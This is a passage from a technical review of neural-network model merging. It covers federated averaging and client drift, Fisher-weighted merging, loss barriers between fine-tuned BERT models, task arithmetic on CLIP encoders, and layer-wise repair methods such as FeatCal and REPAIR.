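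x = (1 − r₂)/(2 − r₁ − r₂)

| Local steps between averages | Final weight | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.462 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 1.375 |

When the clients take only a few steps, the one with the steeper loss moves further, so it has more influence on the average. After 1,000 steps each has reached its own optimum, and their weights no longer reflect how steep each loss was.

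In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this pull toward separate optima "client drift". They prove that it can slow federated averaging even when every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. Smaller local steps reduce the drift but require more rounds.

Their method, SCAFFOLD, corrects each client's gradient using an estimate of how it differs from the average gradient. At the joint optimum in the example, the clients' gradients are 10/11 and −10/11. Subtracting each constant from that client's gradient gives both clients an optimum of 10/11, so they can take many steps without drifting apart. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) also describes the ideal correction as one that makes all clients converge to the same optimum.

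Frequent averaging also keeps neural networks closer together, because every client starts each round from the same weights. This matters because the error from averaging nonlinear networks grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Training also continues after each average, so the layers can adapt to one another again, whereas a single average at the end leaves any mismatch uncorrected. Experts that have already finished training separately get neither benefit unless they are trained further.

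### Weighting by curvature

For finished models, another remedy is to give more weight to the model whose loss curves more sharply. In the example the curvatures are 1 and 10, so the weighted average is

(1 × 0 + 10 × 1)/(1 + 10) = 10/11

This is exactly the joint optimum. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, apply the same idea to every weight in a network. If θᵢⱼ is weight j in model i, their merged value is

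θⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢFᵢⱼθᵢⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢFᵢⱼ

Here λᵢ sets the overall importance of model i, and Fᵢⱼ is the Fisher information. Each client can estimate F without sharing its data, by squaring the gradient of the log-probability its model gives a label and averaging over training inputs and over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. This takes about as much computation as training on the same examples. At an optimum, F matches the curvature of the loss. If all the models have the same λ and F, the formula gives the plain mean.

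The method assumes that every model has reached an optimum and that a quadratic curve describes its loss well as far as the merged weights. It also treats the weights as independent, because storing the curvature for every pair of weights would take too much memory. The two-weight network violates these assumptions. The Fisher values are in the ratio 1 to 9 for (3, 1) and 9 to 1 for (1, 3), so Fisher merging gives (1.2, 1.2), which computes 1.44x. The plain average's 4x is closer to the correct 3x.

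Matena and Raffel merged five BERT models fine-tuned on the same data. Fisher merging beat the plain average on all three language tasks they tested and roughly matched the prediction ensemble. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested models fine-tuned on eight different datasets, and replaced the Fisher values with the running average of squared gradients that many optimizers already keep. This substitute takes less compute and worked considerably better than the Fisher values, although it could do badly when the models had not finished training. The usefulness of merging weights may therefore depend on more than how accurately they measure curvature.

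### Clients with different classes

Much of the early evidence on federated averaging concerns label skew, in which clients have different mixes of classes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, divided each of three datasets among ten clients. In the most extreme split, each client had only one class. The table gives the loss of accuracy compared with training on pooled data, using small batches and averaging after every pass through the local data:

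| Classes per client | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.8 points | 15.6 points | 15.1 points |
| One | 11.3 points | 51.3 points | 54.5 points |

Starting from an already trained network did not solve the problem. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when training continued with federated averaging on skewed data.

Zhao and colleagues measured skew by adding up the absolute differences between each class's share at a client and its share overall. With ten equally common classes, a client with only one class has a skew of 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slowly at first, from 81.0% with no skew to 78.2% at 1.08, and then sharply, to 69.1% at 1.62 and 44.0% at 1.8. Giving every client a shared dataset 5% the size of the full one raised accuracy by about 30 points in a highly skewed case.

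They attributed the loss of accuracy to weight divergence, the distance between the averaged network and one trained on pooled data from the same starting weights. Divergence grew with skew in every layer, most clearly in the first convolutional layer and the last layer. They also proved an upper bound on the divergence that grows with the skew, the learning rate and the number of steps between averages. But skew could increase divergence and reduce accuracy separately, so the experiment does not show that divergence caused the loss of accuracy.

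The evidence on how often to average was mixed. When each client had data from only one class, using larger batches, and so fewer local steps between averages, reduced the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 from 51 points to 38. But with those larger batches, averaging after every five passes over the local data did no worse than averaging after every pass.

### Retraining the classifier

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, looked for the layers that differ most between clients. They fed the same CIFAR-10 test images to ten clients' networks and used centered kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare each layer's outputs across clients. Similarity fell with depth and was lowest at the classifier. Early in training, each client's classifier had larger weights for classes with more examples in that client's data.

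They then froze the averaged network's encoder and retrained only its classifier on pooled data. Smaller values of the parameter α gave clients more uneven mixes of classes. Retraining raised accuracy from 68.6% to 72.5% at α = 0.5, from 58.6% to 64.7% at α = 0.1, and from 52.3% to 57.5% at α = 0.05. Keeping the local classifiers' weights close to the shared ones during training raised accuracy by less than half a point. Kim and Shin (2023), in *Learning From Drift*, similarly found that constraining the classifier's outputs helped more than constraining its weights.

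Pooling the data defeats the purpose of federated learning, so Luo and colleagues also devised a version that avoids it. Each client sends the mean and covariance of its features for each class. The server uses these to generate artificial features and retrains the classifier on them. On CIFAR-10, this recovered roughly half to two thirds of the improvement from retraining on pooled data, reaching 62.7% accuracy at α = 0.1.

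Recent studies support the idea that the classifier is part of the problem, but they disagree about how much. *GC-Fed* (2025) also treats it as a major source of variation between clients, especially when some clients lack whole classes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) tested how much useful information remains in the averaged encoder. The researchers froze the encoder of a CIFAR-10 network, then either adjusted its existing classifier on 200 balanced images or trained a new one on the full training set:

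| Data split | Averaged network (%) | Classifier adjusted on 200 images (%) | New classifier, all training images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix at every client | 68.3 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 66.9 |
| α = 0.05 | 43.1 | 53.3 | 64.7 |

Under the strongest skew, a new classifier recovered 21.6 of the 25.2 lost points. The averaged encoder still separated the classes fairly well, but the averaged classifier could not use its features. Luo and colleagues gained only about five points at the same α, so the size of the effect depends on the setup. The newer experiment also pruned almost all of the clients' weights during training to make the networks easier to analyse, but unpruned networks showed the same general pattern.

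The researchers also searched the averaged network for small subnetworks that recognise each class. They found one that identified every cat, even though the full network identified none. This is weaker evidence than the retrained classifiers provide, because the score counts only pictures of cats, so a subnetwork that labelled every picture "cat" would also score 100%.

*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the features. As skew increased, features from different classes became harder to tell apart, and the classifier's weights matched each class's typical features less closely. Retraining the classifier can fix a poor match, but it cannot restore distinctions that the encoder has lost. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) also found that strong skew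 moved clients' internal representations away from the shared model's, and that some clients' representations stayed unusually far from it throughout training.

### Choosing which layers to average

If some layers suffer more from averaging, clients could share the others and keep those to themselves. Each client would then have its own network. Adilova and colleagues tested this with their ResNet-18, using two levels of label skew on CIFAR-10 and then giving each client a different DomainNet image style. The table gives the clients' mean accuracy:

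| Layers averaged | α = 3 (%) | α = 0.01 (%) | Image styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.8 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| None | 50.3 | 91.8 | 23.0 |
| All but the classifier | 61.7 | 91.7 | 22.1 |
| Classifier only | 50.3 | 93.9 | 15.7 |
| Middle layers only | 50.6 | 94.2 | 17.4 |
| All but the middle layers | 50.4 | 92.4 | 12.0 |

At α = 0.01, each client had very few classes to tell apart, so clients did well training alone and very badly when all layers were averaged. When clients' images differed in style instead, averaging all layers beat training alone. Knowing which layers cause the barrier helped little under label skew, since averaging only the middle layers gave similar results to averaging all the others.

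Adilova and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers makes no significant difference, partly because accuracy varied by around 8% between clients. That conclusion seems too strong for the image styles, where the partial averages ranged from 12.0% to 22.1%. It also fits poorly with the results at α = 3, where averaging everything but the classifier beat the other partial averages by 11 points.

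*PLayer-FL* (Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsoy, 2025) gives a more useful rule for choosing which layers to share. After one pass through the data, early layers still produced similar outputs across clients and lay in flat regions of the loss, while later layers had diverged and were more sensitive to change. For each layer, the method multiplies every weight by its gradient, squares the results and takes their mean. It keeps a running total of these means from the input onward and stops sharing layers where the total jumps.

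They compared this rule with a randomly chosen stopping point on seven datasets. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally:

| Dataset | No averaging | All layers | Layers chosen by the rule | Random stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.9 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Handwritten characters | 56.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
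| CIFAR-10 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 65.7 |
| Skin images, by hospital | 53.1 | 43.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Heart disease, by hospital | 42.0 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| Tweets, by user | 57.4 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Hospital notes, by diagnosis | 58.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 |

The rule beat the random stopping point on six datasets and tied on the seventh, so the choice of which layers to average can matter. On the two datasets divided by hospital, the rule avoided most of the harm from averaging every layer, but the hospitals still did slightly better by training alone.

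## Averaging language models that learned different rules

Neyshabur and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network generally have no loss barrier between them. But in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between some pairs of BERT models that shared their pretrained weights, training data and settings. Models on opposite sides of a barrier also tended to behave differently on sentences written to expose shortcuts.

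### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

Each model performed one of three tasks. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in CoLA, whether a sentence is acceptable English. Juneja and colleagues studied 100 models for MNLI, 100 for QQP and 48 for CoLA. Within each task, the models differed only in their random seed. For MNLI and QQP, the seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classification head.

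A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences share words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". The diagnostic set HANS contains many such pairs. Juneja and colleagues mainly used the part of HANS in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relies entirely on word overlap gets every pair in that part wrong. They used questions with reordered words for QQP, and sentences from linguistics papers outside the training set for CoLA.

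"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" took the five best and five worst MNLI models on the word-overlap test and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences along the straight line between the weights of each pair. The loss stayed low between models in the same group. Between models from different groups, it tended to rise, forming a barrier, and averaged models on a barrier were also less accurate.

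To sort all the models into groups, the researchers used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.4, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.5. The whole line has no barrier because its middle is lower than its ends, but the stretch between the two 0.4s has a bump of 0.05. The convexity gap is therefore 0.05. Grouping by this measure gave the following mean scores, all multiplied by 100:

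| Task and test data | Measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary sentences | Accuracy | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI, misleading word overlap | Accuracy | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP, ordinary questions | F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP, reordered words | F1 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA, familiar sources | Matthews correlation | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA, new sources | Matthews correlation | 53.7 | 57.6 |

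The MNLI groups differed by half a point on ordinary sentences and by 20 points on misleading ones. The larger group still relied on the shortcut and got seven out of ten misleading pairs wrong. The 12 models in the smaller group also tended to do better than the larger group on another part of HANS, where the second sentence is a complete phrase from the first. For example, "If the bus leaves, Anna will walk" does not imply "The bus leaves". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

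The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The QQP groups differed by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic set, and the researchers acknowledge that word order may not be the right description of how they differ. On CoLA, the smaller group contained only one model.

Longer training did not generally bring the groups together. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but those near either group's centre moved closer to it.

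### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Two models can have the same accuracy on familiar data because their rules usually give the same answers on it. If two rules give the same answer on 98 of 100 test sentences, their accuracies can differ by at most two points, even if the rules disagree on every sentence in a diagnostic set.

Even models with identical outputs, such as the two-weight networks (3, 1) and (1, 3), can average to a model that performs badly. To find out whether two models can be averaged, we have to test the average.

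Juneja and colleagues suggest that barriers between groups of models could explain why Wortsman's uniform soups failed on text. That seems unlikely for the worst failure, the BERT-base soup that scored zero on grammatical acceptability (CoLA), because only one of Juneja's 48 CoLA models had substantial barriers with the others. Wortsman's team gave a more plausible explanation, that the training settings varied widely.

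### Other explanations for the BERT barriers

These barriers could also have causes other than different rules. Juneja and colleagues checked the order of the hidden units using the method from Git Re-Basin. They found that the units already matched without reordering, although they caution that a better order might exist. They also measured how sharply the loss rose around each model, but this sharpness predicted performance on HANS much less well than group membership did.

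Distance is harder to rule out as an explanation, because grouping the models by the plain distance between their weights also predicted their behaviour on HANS very well. But for a given distance, the size of the convexity gap depended on whether the two models belonged to the same group, so distance alone does not determine the barrier.

The classification heads may matter most. When the researchers trained each head on the frozen encoder before fine-tuning the whole network, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the clear groups disappeared, while scores on examples with misleading word overlap changed only slightly. Much of the barrier therefore seems to depend on how the heads are initialized. In DiWA, too, starting from different heads hurt the weight average, although it helped the ensemble.

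### RoBERTa and longer pretraining

Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with slightly different methods. The RoBERTa models did much better on examples with misleading word overlap and did not form clear groups. Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT might also have benefited from more pretraining.

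*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, develops this suggestion, proposing that longer pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run relies on it. As further evidence, the post cites *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022), which found that later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce linearly connected models. The post notes that each of those experiments used only one pair of models.

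Juneja and colleagues found convexity gaps for RoBERTa's models that were similar in size to BERT's, so the post overstates the result when it treats RoBERTa's models as free of barriers. Unlike BERT's gaps, RoBERTa's did not divide the models into groups. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in more than the length of their pretraining, and Kwok and colleagues found cases where more pretraining made a language model less stable.

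What a model learns in pretraining may affect merging as much as how long it trains. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned weights merge better when the base model already did well on the fine-tuning data. Familiar data may require smaller changes to the weights, which would explain this result.

### Image models trained on planted cues

The BERT models learned their rules by chance. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) instead controlled which rules image classifiers learned. In one experiment, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the correct class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on the original images ignored it.

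Two models are called mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. A model that relies on a box in the image is not similar in this sense to one that relies on the pictured object, because moving the box at random hurts only the first model.

The straight line between a box-reliant model and an ordinary one had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units. A curved path could avoid the barrier, but they had to train it on a particular dataset, and it did not keep performance steady when they altered the cue. A curved path also doesn't help plain averaging, which always uses the midpoint of the straight line.

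Lubana and colleagues then fine-tuned box-reliant models on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the models usually stayed linearly connected to their starting weights and still relied on the box when the images had boxes again. A high learning rate produced a barrier and removed the reliance on the box. Starting from a model trained with a box in every image had the same effect, because that model had learned nothing useful about the objects.

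They next trained a model to have a barrier on the line back to its starting weights. They also added a second training goal, which made its features similar for images with and without the box. The table shows results for networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of its images, after fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes:

| Method | No box (%) | Correct box (%) | Random box (%) | Correct box, wrong picture (%) |
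|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Both added goals | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Similar features only | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |

In the last column, a high score means the network followed the box and ignored the picture. Forcing a barrier helped remove this habit, but much of the improvement came from the other goal. In a related test with clothing pictures as the cue, a network trained with a forced barrier but without that goal was 74.2% accurate with no cue and 40.4% accurate with a correct one. It had learned to avoid the answer the cue suggested, so a barrier can accompany a change of rule without leading to the right rule.

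### What the theory proves

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models have no linear connection, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered units, they must use different rules. They prove a limited form of the converse, that certain differences in rules prevent a linear connection in a simple network with one hidden layer.

The network adds the outputs of its hidden units, which replace negative values with zero. Suppose that, for the same input, a unit receives 2 in one network and −2 in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. After averaging the weights, the unit receives 0 and outputs 0. No other unit can compensate for this shortfall, because every unit has the same positive weight in the sum and averaging the weights never raises a unit's output above the mean. Two perfect models can therefore stay perfect along the line between their weights only if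 their matching units are active on the same inputs.

The researchers then consider rules of different complexity, which need different numbers of boundaries to separate the classes. They argue that networks that learn such rules have hidden units that activate on different shares of the inputs, so no reordering can match the units. The theorem assumes zero training loss and artificial data. It doesn't cover different rules of equal complexity or prove the conjecture that every barrier comes from different rules.

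Models that learned different rules can also be linearly connected. Suppose a linear model outputs a weighted sum of a shape score and a colour score, and both scores equal the correct answer y in the training data. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only shape, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only colour. Their average, (½, ½), is also correct on the training data, as is every other point on the line between them, so there is no loss barrier. If the colour score becomes −y at test time, the shape model still outputs y, the colour model outputs −y, and their average outputs zero.

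### Averages of models from different datasets

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) found in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* that RoBERTa models could often be averaged even when their training data differed. They interpolated between the weights of five models trained on MNLI and five trained on ESNLI, both datasets about whether one sentence implies another. They also paired the MNLI models with five trained on SST2, a dataset for classifying text as positive or negative. In both cases, the interpolated models did as well as or better than the originals on average over a wider set of tasks.

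They also mixed several models in random proportions:

| Models mixed | Test data | How often a mixture beat an original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MNLI | MNLI | 88% |
| Trained on sentence-implication datasets | Sentence-implication datasets | 96.7% |
| Trained on varied language datasets | The same varied datasets | 90% |

Moving past either end of the line soon raised the loss. Gueta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models lie near the edge of a region of good weights, and that averages lie further inside it.

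Their test was easier for the averages in two ways. They trained a new classification head on every encoder, including the averaged ones, before measuring its loss on each dataset, so no average had to work with a head made for different features. They also took the mean loss over many datasets, most of which a given model had not trained on, so better results on new tasks could hide worse results on the models' own tasks, as in Wortsman's soup of models from six datasets.

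The new heads may explain much of the disagreement with other studies. Gueta and colleagues report that Qin and colleagues found that weights between those of models trained on different tasks performed no better than chance, and they introduced new heads to make such comparisons meaningful. The new heads might also explain why Gueta and colleagues found low losses between RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, where Juneja and colleagues found sizeable convexity gaps. The choice of measure could contribute too, since a line can have a convexity gap even when its midpoint has a lower loss than both ends.

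### Does the barrier cause the failure?

The averaged model is the midpoint of the line between the two networks, so a high loss there is the failure we need to explain, not its cause. Lubana's experiments give good evidence that learning different rules can raise this loss, because changing the cue changed both the rule and the barrier. The BERT results fit this explanation but are less conclusive, because a poor fit between encoder and head could also raise the loss. A more decisive test would average encoders from the two MNLI groups and train a new head on the result. If the barrier disappeared, the main problem would be the fit between encoder and head.

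Barriers can also have other causes. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks, different optimizers (the algorithms that update the weights) can lead to perfect solutions separated by a barrier. In its experiments with small GPT-2 models, allowing the path between solutions to bend greatly reduced the barrier.

Recent tests on language models also show that merging can still work when the barrier grows. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) studied experts trained with LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a small number of directions. Barriers grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overtrained experts, and merging still worked. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) merged fully fine-tuned T5 models for seven language tasks. The plain average reached 65.2% accuracy when the experts had trained for 1,024 steps and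 remained at that level at 2,048 steps, while all the other merging methods peaked at 256 steps.

A difference in rules can be useful. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, found that merging language models strengthened what the models had in common and usually weakened what only one had learned. They used this to reduce models' reliance on shortcuts. The same process could remove a correct rule that only one model had learned, even if there was no barrier on ordinary test data.

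## How errors pass through the layers of a merged classifier

Researchers often test merging by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder separately on several classification tasks and merging the resulting encoders. Each task keeps its own fixed head, as in Wortsman's soup of models from six datasets. Any loss of accuracy must then come from the merged encoder's features, so we can trace the error through the encoder layer by layer.

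### Eight tasks in one encoder

Most of these tests include task arithmetic, which multiplies the sum of the task vectors by a chosen scale λ:

merged weights = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_K)

The uniform average is the special case λ = 1/K, or 0.125 for eight experts. A larger λ keeps more of what each expert learned for its own task but also adds more of the changes made for the other seven.

*FEATCAL* (2026) gives recent results for ViT-B/32 on eight tasks, four of which appear here:

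| Accuracy (%) | Cars | Scenes | House numbers | Traffic signs | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 59.8 | 63.2 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 48.2 |
| Separate experts | 78.3 | 75.0 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 90.3 |
| One network trained on all eight | 76.6 | 72.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 88.6 |
| Uniform average | 62.4 | 65.4 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.7 | 57.0 | 77.9 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
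| AdaMerging | 71.2 | 67.9 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 82.7 |
| WUDI-Merging | 72.5 | 68.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 84.5 |

AdaMerging uses unlabelled test images to tune a separate scale for each layer. WUDI-Merging needs no data because it estimates each layer's inputs from the task vectors.

The uniform average beat pretrained CLIP on all eight tasks but scored 24 points below the experts on average. Task arithmetic had nearly the same mean accuracy as the uniform average. It did better on house numbers and traffic signs but fell below pretrained CLIP on cars and scenes. The network trained on all the tasks together came within two points of the experts, so one encoder has enough capacity for all eight tasks.

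The gap was wider with 20 tasks, where task arithmetic scored 60.6% and the experts scored 90.3%. With the larger ViT-L/14, task arithmetic scored 70.3% and the experts scored 93.1%.

### New mismatch and inherited drift

*FEATCAL* compares the merged encoder with one expert on the same image. Let Eₙ be layer n of the expert and aₙ the features it produces. Let Mₙ be layer n of the merged encoder and bₙ its features. The drift at layer n is the difference between the two sets of features:

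dₙ = bₙ − aₙ = Mₙ(bₙ₋₁) − Eₙ(aₙ₋₁)

Now subtract and add Mₙ(aₙ₋₁), which is what the merged layer would produce from the expert's input:

dₙ = [Mₙ(aₙ₋₁) − Eₙ(aₙ₋₁)] + [Mₙ(bₙ₋₁) − Mₙ(aₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the new mismatch, the difference between the outputs of the merged layer and the expert's layer when both receive the expert's input. The second is inherited drift, the change in the merged layer's output that results from earlier merged layers changing its input.

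For example, take the networks (3, 1) and (1, 3) from earlier and give both a third layer that multiplies by 2. Each network computes 6x. Their average is (2, 2, 2), which computes 8x. With an input of 1, the average compares with the first network as follows:

| Layer | Expert's output | Merged output | New mismatch | Inherited drift | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
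| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the second layer, the drift from the first layer cancels part of the new mismatch. The third layer is identical in both networks, so it creates no mismatch, but it doubles the incoming drift. Comparing the third layer's weights would reveal no problem, even though that layer's output has the largest drift.

For nonlinear layers, let Aₙ be the merged layer's average derivative along the straight line from aₙ₋₁ to bₙ₋₁, and let mₙ be the new mismatch. Then

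dₙ = Aₙdₙ₋₁ + mₙ

After three layers this gives

d₃ = A₃A₂m₁ + A₃m₂ + m₃

In the example, that is 2 × 2 × (−1) + 2 × 3 + 0 = 2.

Averaged layers may no longer fit each other because each expert's later layers were trained on features from its own earlier layers, but in the merged network they receive features that no expert produced. The recursion also helps explain why Adilova and colleagues could average a single layer with little harm. Only that layer created a mismatch, whereas averaging the whole network can create one at every layer.

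The merged network chooses the same class as the expert if drift changes every class score by less than half the gap between the expert's two highest scores. For example, if the expert scores cat at 10, dog at 7 and every other class lower, changes of less than 1.5 cannot alter the choice. A change of any size also preserves the choice if it is the same for every class.

### Residual connections

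Each part of a transformer block adds its result to its input, so its output is x + g(x). This addition is called a residual connection. The drift then becomes

dₙ = dₙ₋₁ + rₙ + mₙ

where rₙ is the change in g's result caused by the drifted input. The residual connection carries all the earlier drift forward, and rₙ can reduce or enlarge it. If the inherited drift is 2 and there is no new mismatch, an rₙ of −1 reduces the drift to 1, while an rₙ of +1 raises it to 3.

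*FEATCAL* also proves that drift must grow when dₙ₋₁ + rₙ is at least 1 + γ times as long as dₙ₋₁ and the new mismatch is at most η times as long as dₙ₋₁, where η is smaller than γ. The drift then grows by a factor of at least 1 + γ − η. With γ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, it grows by at least 10% per layer and more than triples over 12 such layers. Real layers need not meet these conditions, and drift can shrink in some of them.

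### Repairing the layers in order

The repair method, FeatCal, starts from a network that is already merged and works from the input toward the output:

1. Run a small set of images from each task through the merged network, including any layers already repaired, and through that task's expert.
2. Record the inputs that the next layer receives in both networks.
3. Choose new weights for the layer that bring its outputs closer to the experts' outputs without moving far from a reference point based on the merged and pretrained weights.
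4. Repeat with the next layer.

FeatCal's main calculation for each weight matrix is a regression with an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent. It also adds nothing to the finished network.

The method computes each layer's target output by applying the expert's weights to a mixture of inputs, which for CLIP is 30% the expert's and 70% the merged network's. Using only the expert's inputs would make the target the expert's exact output, which can lower accuracy because each layer then has to correct the drift from earlier layers as well as its own mismatch.

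| Mean accuracy on eight tasks (%) | Before repair | After Surgery | After FeatCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 66.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5 | 77.0 | 85.5 |
| AdaMerging | 82.7 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| WUDI-Merging | 84.5 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

Surgery is an older method that trains extra modules to correct the final features. FeatCal used 256 images per task and took 53 seconds. With only eight images per task, it raised task arithmetic's accuracy to 82.9%. With blurred, noisy or foggy images, accuracy was 74% to 77%, compared with 67.5% without repair.

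After repair, the average cosine similarity between the merged and expert features on car pictures rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but the encoder's task vector became less aligned with the expert's on every task. Two networks' features can therefore become more similar while their weight changes become less similar. Feature similarity also does not explain all the accuracy gains. On traffic signs, FeatCal was more accurate than Surgery, although its features were slightly less similar to the expert's.

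FeatCal helped language models less. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the mean score of the merged domain experts from 63.5 to 65.8, still below the 68.5 that the original model scored before this fine-tuning.

*CrossMean* (Eliasof, 2026) addresses the same drift while building the merged network. It extends RegMean, which gives each expert more influence over the directions that its own inputs use. Suppose a layer has two inputs. One expert uses only the first and has weights (4, 0), while the other uses only the second and has weights (0, 6). The uniform average is (2, 3), which halves both experts' outputs. RegMean gives (4, 6), which reproduces them exactly.

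RegMean measures each layer's inputs in the separate experts, so it ignores the drift a layer inherits from earlier merged layers. Measuring the inputs in the merged network instead improved results by between a fraction of a percent and several percent, depending on the tasks, so the importance of inherited drift varies. CrossMean feeds each merged layer its actual inputs, and its target outputs are a compromise between outputs computed from those inputs and the experts' own. It beat RegMean on eight-task tests with five image encoders, and also with BERT.

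### Shrinking activations

One kind of drift makes a layer's activations vary less from one input to another. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, call this variance collapse. Suppose a hidden unit's activations have the same variance V in two networks, and let ρ be the correlation between them. In the first layer, before any nonlinearity, the averaged unit's value is exactly the mean of the two, so its variance is

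V(1 + ρ)/2

If ρ is 1, no variance is lost. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4, even after reordering the units to match, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer kept 70%, only 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is not exact beyond the first layer, but measured variance also fell more than tenfold by the final layers of a VGG network and a ResNet-50, and almost to zero in a 35-layer perceptron. A network whose last activations barely vary gives nearly the same output for every image.

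The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each unit in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation match the averages for the two source networks. This raised the accuracy of an averaged ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 66.0% to 94.1%, close to the original networks' 95.5%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, still 20 points short of the originals.

The merged network's accuracy depends heavily on the type of normalization layer. Batch normalization uses statistics stored during training, so it does not correct for shrinkage in the merged network. Layer normalization recalculates its statistics for each input, which may stop the shrinkage from building up. An average of wide ResNet-20 networks reached 32.3% accuracy with batch normalization and 90.3% with layer normalization. REPAIR raised both above 93%.

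Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, trace the collapse to the shrinking of the part of the activations that depends on the input. Suppose every layer shrinks this part to 70% of its size. After eight layers only 6% of it is left, but a bias added in the last layer has not shrunk at all. The output can then depend mostly on the biases, which are the same for every image. They also find that residual connections can help merging. This is compatible with *FEATCAL*'s analysis, since a connection that carries drift forward also carries the useful signal.

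Both of these papers studied networks that started from different random weights. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, came closer to the question of a shared start. They measured the loss of variance in a merge of experts from two different pretrained networks, and it grew with depth. For experts with a shared start, they report only how accuracy changed after a correction. The correction matches each unit's mean and variance to those of the expert for the current task:

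| Encoder and pretraining data | Tasks | Expert accuracy kept by the uniform average (%) | After correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 1.2 million images | 4 | 70.9 | 88.9 |
| VGG16, 1.2 million images | 12 | 54.4 | 73.4 |
| ViT-B/16, 1.2 million images | 4 | 59.3 | 70.6 |
| ViT-B/16, 1.2 million images | 12 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B/16, 14 million images | 4 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| ViT-B/16, 14 million images | 12 | 88.9 | 97.1 |

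Averaging therefore seems to disturb the activations even when the networks share a starting point, and some variance collapse is likely. But the correction also changes the units' means, so we can't tell from the gains how much the variance had shrunk. In one case the correction did not help.

The pretraining data mattered even more. Averaging 12 experts kept 88.9% of their accuracy with the larger pretraining set but only 31.6% with the smaller one. Experts from the weaker pretrained network also had a barrier on the line between their starting and fine-tuned weights.

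### Choosing signs and dropping changes

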